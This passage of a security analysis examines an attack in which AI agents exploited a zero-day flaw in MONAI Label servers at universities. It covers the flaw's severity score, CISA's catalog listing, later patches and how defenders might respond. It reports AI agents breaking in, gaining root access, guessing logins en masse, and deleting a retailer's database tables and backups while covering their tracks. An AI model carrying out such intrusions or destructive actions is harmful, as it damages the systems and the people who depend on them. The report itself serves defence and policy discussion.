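Scores of 9.0 and above count as critical. The 9.8 assumes a server with its default settings, and it counts the control an attacker can gain after the file write as well as the write itself. Suriq's Jack notes that even with the login turned on, anyone with an ordinary annotator's account could exploit the flaw. If the attacker needs such an account, the third number falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.8, just below critical. If no account were needed but the attacker could only alter files, not read data or disrupt the server, the score would be 7.5.

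The score does not depend on how many people use the program. A flaw with the same eight ratings in software on a hundred million computers would also get 9.8. The score also does not measure how hard the flaw was to find, because the rating for unusual conditions covers only how reliably an attack works once somebody knows about the flaw. A server that holds public scans behind a firewall gets the same score as one that holds patients' records and is exposed to the internet. CVSS has optional ratings for an owner's circumstances and for the state of exploits and fixes, but the published score does not use them. In version 3.1, the ratings for exploits and fixes can only lower a score, so even proof that attackers were using the flaw could not have raised it above 9.8.

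### CISA's two answers about exploitation

CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on Monday 23 November. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that the agency cited evidence of active exploitation. But when Reed checked the CVE record for his newsletter of 25 November, CISA's assessment there still listed exploitation as "none".

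The most likely explanation is a delay. CISA's analysts add short assessments to many new CVE records, often soon after publication, noting whether there is no known exploitation, a public demonstration or active attacks. The KEV catalog is a separate list with its own procedure. An analyst could have assessed the record on 20 or 21 November, and nobody may have gone back to it after the catalog entry. Each assessment is dated, and if CISA made this one after 23 November, it would really contradict the catalog.

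A delay does not fully excuse the assessment of "none", which was doubtful from the start because, according to the record's own description, attackers had used the flaw. The analyst may have wanted more evidence than a news report, or may have dealt with the record before reading the sources. Either way, an organisation that ranks its repairs by this field alone would have given the flaw a lower priority than CISA did.

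CISA's long-standing criteria for its catalog require a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. The flaw received its number on 20 November, users could install a release with a remedy from 22 November, and CISA listed the flaw on 23 November. CISA may not have been waiting for the release, though, because a workaround can also count as a remedy.

Federal civilian agencies had three days to act, until 26 November. That was Thanksgiving, so most of their staff had only until Wednesday. Networks Asia calls this a short window and suggests that other organisations use the deadline as a benchmark, although it does not bind them. CISA's entry lists the flaw's use in ransomware attacks as unknown, which means only that CISA has not recorded a confirmed case.

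CISA has not explained why it allowed so little time for this flaw. thenote.app's *CISA Adds Three Known Exploited Vulnerabilities to Catalog*, a summary of an earlier alert, describes a directive for agencies to prioritize listed flaws, especially those that give an attacker complete control. The MONAI Label flaw could give an attacker that control over a server like the university's. The directive also requires agencies to check for a break-in before they install an update. Checking first makes sense because an update can erase traces of an intruder without removing the intruder's access, but it leaves less of the three days for the repair.

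### The releases after the first repair

Version 0.8.6 repaired the flaw the agents had used and, Suriq's Jack reports, a second path traversal flaw in the way the server unpacked archives that users sent to it. The second flaw has no CVE number of its own in the release notes, but outsiders could reach it under the same default settings. Anyone who copied only the October fix into an old installation might therefore have left the second flaw open.

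Version 0.8.8 followed on 25 November and closed two more critical flaws in the same server. Reed's newsletter that day still repeated the maintainers' advice to install 0.8.6, but Suriq's Jack told readers the next day to go straight to 0.8.8. There is no sign that attackers had used the two new flaws. The publicity may have led people to examine the program more closely and find them, though neither writer says who did.

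The federal deadline applied only to the flaw in the catalog. An agency that installed 0.8.6 on Tuesday 24 November met the deadline, but by Wednesday it was running a version with two publicly known critical flaws.

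## How the universities were told and what defenders can do

Amazon told Greig that it "worked with a government partner to notify" the universities, and Reed takes this to mean that the partner delivered the news. Neither names the government. The universities were not AWS customers, so Amazon may have had no contacts there, and an administrator is more likely to trust a call from a national agency than an unexpected message from a foreign company.

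No press account gives the date of the warning. A university warned in mid-September could have disconnected its server within days of the break-in, but one warned in November might have had an intruder with root access for two months. It is also unclear whether "the organizations" include those where the agents failed. The owner of the database without a password also needed a warning.

Amazon has not named the universities or their country, and no university has come forward in the press coverage. Nobody has reported whether the operator took any data, whether the universities have cleaned up their machines, or whether local authorities warned other institutions. Any of this may have happened without becoming public.

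Until the maintainers released the first repaired version on 22 November, naming a university could have led other attackers to a vulnerable server. That was a good reason for silence, but it is weaker now. If the server held identifiable scans, silence may leave the patients unaware that a stranger had control of it. It also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the intruder is gone. Installing the update closes the original way in, but someone with root access may have left another, so the owner would need to rebuild the machine from a clean copy and replace any passwords stored on it.

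### Whether people can respond in time

Amazon recommends that software respond automatically to high-confidence detections while people oversee the outcomes, mainly because, as Moses points out, an agent can finish before many security teams have triaged the alert. TECH+ reports that AWS also cites the persistence of AI attacks.

Neither Greig nor Reed reports a measured triage time from Amazon, so its comparison is hard to test. A rough calculation suggests that it is plausible. Suppose one analyst needs exactly five minutes to judge each alert, and alerts arrive at random, ten an hour on average. The analyst is busy for 50 minutes of every hour, or 83.3% of the time. A standard formula for queues then gives the average time before the analyst opens an alert:

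Average wait = (share of time busy × minutes per alert) ÷ (2 × share of time free)

Average wait = (0.833 × 5) ÷ (2 × 0.167) = 12.5 minutes

Adding the five minutes of work, the decision comes 17.5 minutes after the alarm, longer than the agents needed. If only five alerts arrive in an hour, the average wait falls to 1.8 minutes and the decision comes after 6.8 minutes. The inputs are invented, but the calculation shows that a competent analyst can be too slow because other alerts are waiting. Agents can also make the queue longer, since their failed attempts set off more alarms.

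Speed doesn't help defenders if nothing detects the attack. The MONAI Label server accepted requests from anyone, so the agents' first requests may have looked like ordinary use. Reed suggests limiting how many requests a visitor can make and setting alarms for visitors who probe a program's interface. He notes that Amazon does not say whether the application had either. An alarm for probing could have gone off within the 11 minutes, but a student testing a new script might also set it off, so it would hardly count as a high-confidence alarm.

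A much firmer sign is a new file in a place where the computer runs files automatically. Reed recommends an alarm for this too. A labelling program has little reason to put files there, so software could safely treat a new one as an attack. But in the September attack, that alarm would have gone off only in the later session, when the agents wrote the file that gave them root access. If they got it running within seconds, only an automatic response could have stopped them, and Amazon's advice would have been right for that step. An alarm for any file written outside the storage folder might have given a person much longer to respond, because the agents had already written such files in the first session.

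### When the defence does the damage

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security, has been more cautious than Amazon. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, wrote in September in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that an attacker's problems are largely technical. As Martin (2026) summarises in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, this means that an exploit either works or it doesn't, which gives an automated tool a clear signal to learn from, while defensive work often has no such signal. For example, a week without incidents after a new firewall rule may mean that the rule worked or that nobody attacked.

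Defenders also have more to lose from a mistake, because they work on live systems that other people need, while a failed attack usually does the attacker little harm. One of Chismon's examples is a patch that takes down an organisation's VPN, which staff use to connect remotely. He adds that some board members would see little difference between an attack that shuts down the company's computers and a defensive blunder that does the same. He concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

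Chismon is writing about defence by AI agents, whereas Amazon's advice could be carried out with a fixed rule, such as one that disconnects a server when a particular alarm goes off. This is much more predictable than an agent, but the rule can still disconnect the wrong machine, and an attacker who learns what triggers it could use it to knock a server offline. Using an AI agent instead brings further risks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide from several government agencies, warns of risks from an agent's components, its connections to other systems and the ways people use it downstream.

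Reed had previously argued that a person should approve such actions, and he tries to reconcile this with Amazon's advice. He would automate containment that people can reverse, such as isolating a machine from the network, and leave irreversible steps to a person. According to Reed, during the attacks on online retailers, one of the attacker's agents was cleaning up after itself at a bicycle retailer when it deleted 180 database tables, including the retailer's own backup copies. A defender's agent with the same permissions could make the same mistake.

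The compromise suits a research server. Isolating the university's server would have interrupted some labelling and perhaps ruined a few hours of model training, but an administrator could have reconnected it the next morning. Wiping it automatically could have destroyed months of clinicians' work along with the evidence of the break-in.

It suits a hospital less well. Reconnecting a machine takes a minute, but if doctors needed it to view an emergency patient's scan, the delay may have done permanent harm. Chismon's framework deals with this by treating reversibility as one of five considerations, along with an action's reach, its impact, how critical the affected system is and how predictable the result will be. An organisation could use these to decide in advance which machines its software may disconnect without human approval, and a labelling server would probably be among the first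 chosen.

Chismon does not think organisations can rely on autonomous defence yet. He suggests starting with low-risk jobs, such as having AI summarise threat reports for analysts, and says organisations should meanwhile keep improving their security "the traditional way". The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system intended to use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

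### The warning in the failed logins

The agents were less stealthy than their speed on the MONAI Label server suggests. They made tens of thousands of failed logins elsewhere, and a simple rule could have blocked the source within minutes.

This fits what the NCSC has seen elsewhere. In its 24 November assessment, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), Chismon and two colleagues describe attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". They consider these frameworks noisy and easy to detect, but think future ones may be quieter if their developers prioritise stealth, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

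An alarm about the guessing on the graphics server would have protected the MONAI Label server only if the guessing started before the successful attack, and the published accounts do not establish the order. The alarm also had to reach somebody responsible for both machines. If the servers were at different universities, it would have helped only if the universities shared warnings quickly. Even within one university, blocking the source would have worked only if the agents attacked both machines from the same address.

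Administrators may also have stopped paying attention to failed logins. Any login page on the open internet constantly receives automated guesses, most of them harmless. One source trying about 80 staff names in turn is more suspicious than the total number of failed logins, because it suggests that somebody has studied the institution.

### How far good practice goes against an unknown flaw

The NCSC reports "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and Johnson (2026) notes in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the increase extends across sectors. Martin reports the agency's explanation that hacking frameworks are widely available and that attackers can run them on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale. But the NCSC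 found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that established good practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

The security company Sophos reaches a similar conclusion from its own casework. Its *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes AI as speeding up familiar operations for both attackers and defenders, and calls the evidence of entirely novel attack types "limited rather than absent". Sophos sells protection against these attacks, so it has no commercial reason to play them down.

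The NCSC's assessment names Cairn among the frameworks it discusses, and it appeared four days after Amazon described Cairn's agents finding a zero-day. The two accounts are compatible if by "weaknesses" the NCSC meant types of flaw, since path traversal is an old type. They are also compatible if the NCSC meant only the incidents it had seen itself, because the universities were in East Asia. Those incidents are probably not a fair sample, though, because victims are more likely to notice and report a noisy attack on an old flaw than a quiet attack on an unknown one.

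The MONAI Label case is a useful test of the agency's advice because no update existed when the agents attacked in September. Reed lists the four protections the maintainers recommend: installing the update, turning on the login, keeping the server off untrusted networks and running it without special privileges. Each of the last three could have helped, even though nobody at the university knew about the flaw.

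The agents had no account, so either the login or blocking outside access to the server would have stopped them. The Hacker News stresses that blocking access requires firewall and routing rules, and that a hard-to-guess web address is no substitute. Outside collaborators could still connect through a VPN. But a firewall at the edge of the network does little against someone already inside, as the operator was at the second university, so a server needs the login as well.

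Limiting the program's privileges would have reduced the damage but not prevented the break-in. If its account had been confined to its own folders, the agents would have found it much harder to get root access. They might still have reached the scans and labels, which could be the most valuable data on the server.

Good practice therefore works better against this unknown flaw than one might expect, mainly because the flawed program did not need to be reachable from the public internet. But a university's VPN and main login page have to accept connections from strangers, and an unknown flaw in either could let an attacker in before any password check. Limited privileges, separate networks and good alarms would still help there, but mostly by containing an intruder who has already got in.

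The NCSC has since become more worried. KBY Technologies reports in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) that two AI models solved the hardest practice network built by the UK's AI Security Institute, even though the network contained no deliberately planted flaw. Peter Haigh writes in the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (1 December 2026) that progress in the leading models changes the risk for all organisations. The agency advises organisations to install patches within hours and to expose less to the internet, though only the second measure would have helped the universities in September.

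More flaws of this kind are likely to turn up. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI managing the increasing risks from vulnerabilities* predicts that people will use AI extensively to find flaws in open-source software, because anyone can read the code. It advises organisations to rank repairs by how severe the impact would be, how easy the flaw is to exploit and how accessible the system is. Administrators could then repair the VPN first and a firewalled labelling server a few days later.

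### Who looks after a laboratory's server

These protections are simple, but somebody has to know the server exists to apply them. Reed asks who owns research and imaging software at a university, who last checked whether outsiders could reach it, and whether tools that laboratories install are missing from the central IT inventory. Amazon has not said who ran the server.

A server might end up with nobody in charge of it. For example, a doctoral student installs the program for one study, a colleague at another hospital needs access, and someone opens the server to the internet. The server keeps running after the student graduates. The head of the laboratory assumes that IT looks after it because it is a computer, but the IT department may not know it exists. An outside authority may not step in either. The American order to patch that Constantin reports does not bind a university in East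 Asia.

Neither the laboratory nor the IT department can handle software security alone. Radiologists and students can't be expected to follow security advisories. The IT department may not know which programs a study depends on, and if it bans unapproved software, researchers may well run the same programs where the department is less likely to see them.

The IT department and the laboratory could sensibly divide the work according to what each controls. The IT department runs the firewall, so it can block incoming connections by default and allow exceptions only until a set date and only when a named member of staff takes responsibility for the machine. It can also scan the university's addresses from outside the network, which would reveal forgotten servers even if nobody had registered them. The laboratory would decide who needs an account, keep the program updated and switch it off when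 the study ends.

By requiring a login in new installations, the maintainers could protect more servers than any single university can. Reed, writing three days after the release of version 0.8.6, still describes the login as off by default. Requiring it would add a few minutes to setup and probably bring some complaints from laboratories whose servers were never reachable from outside.
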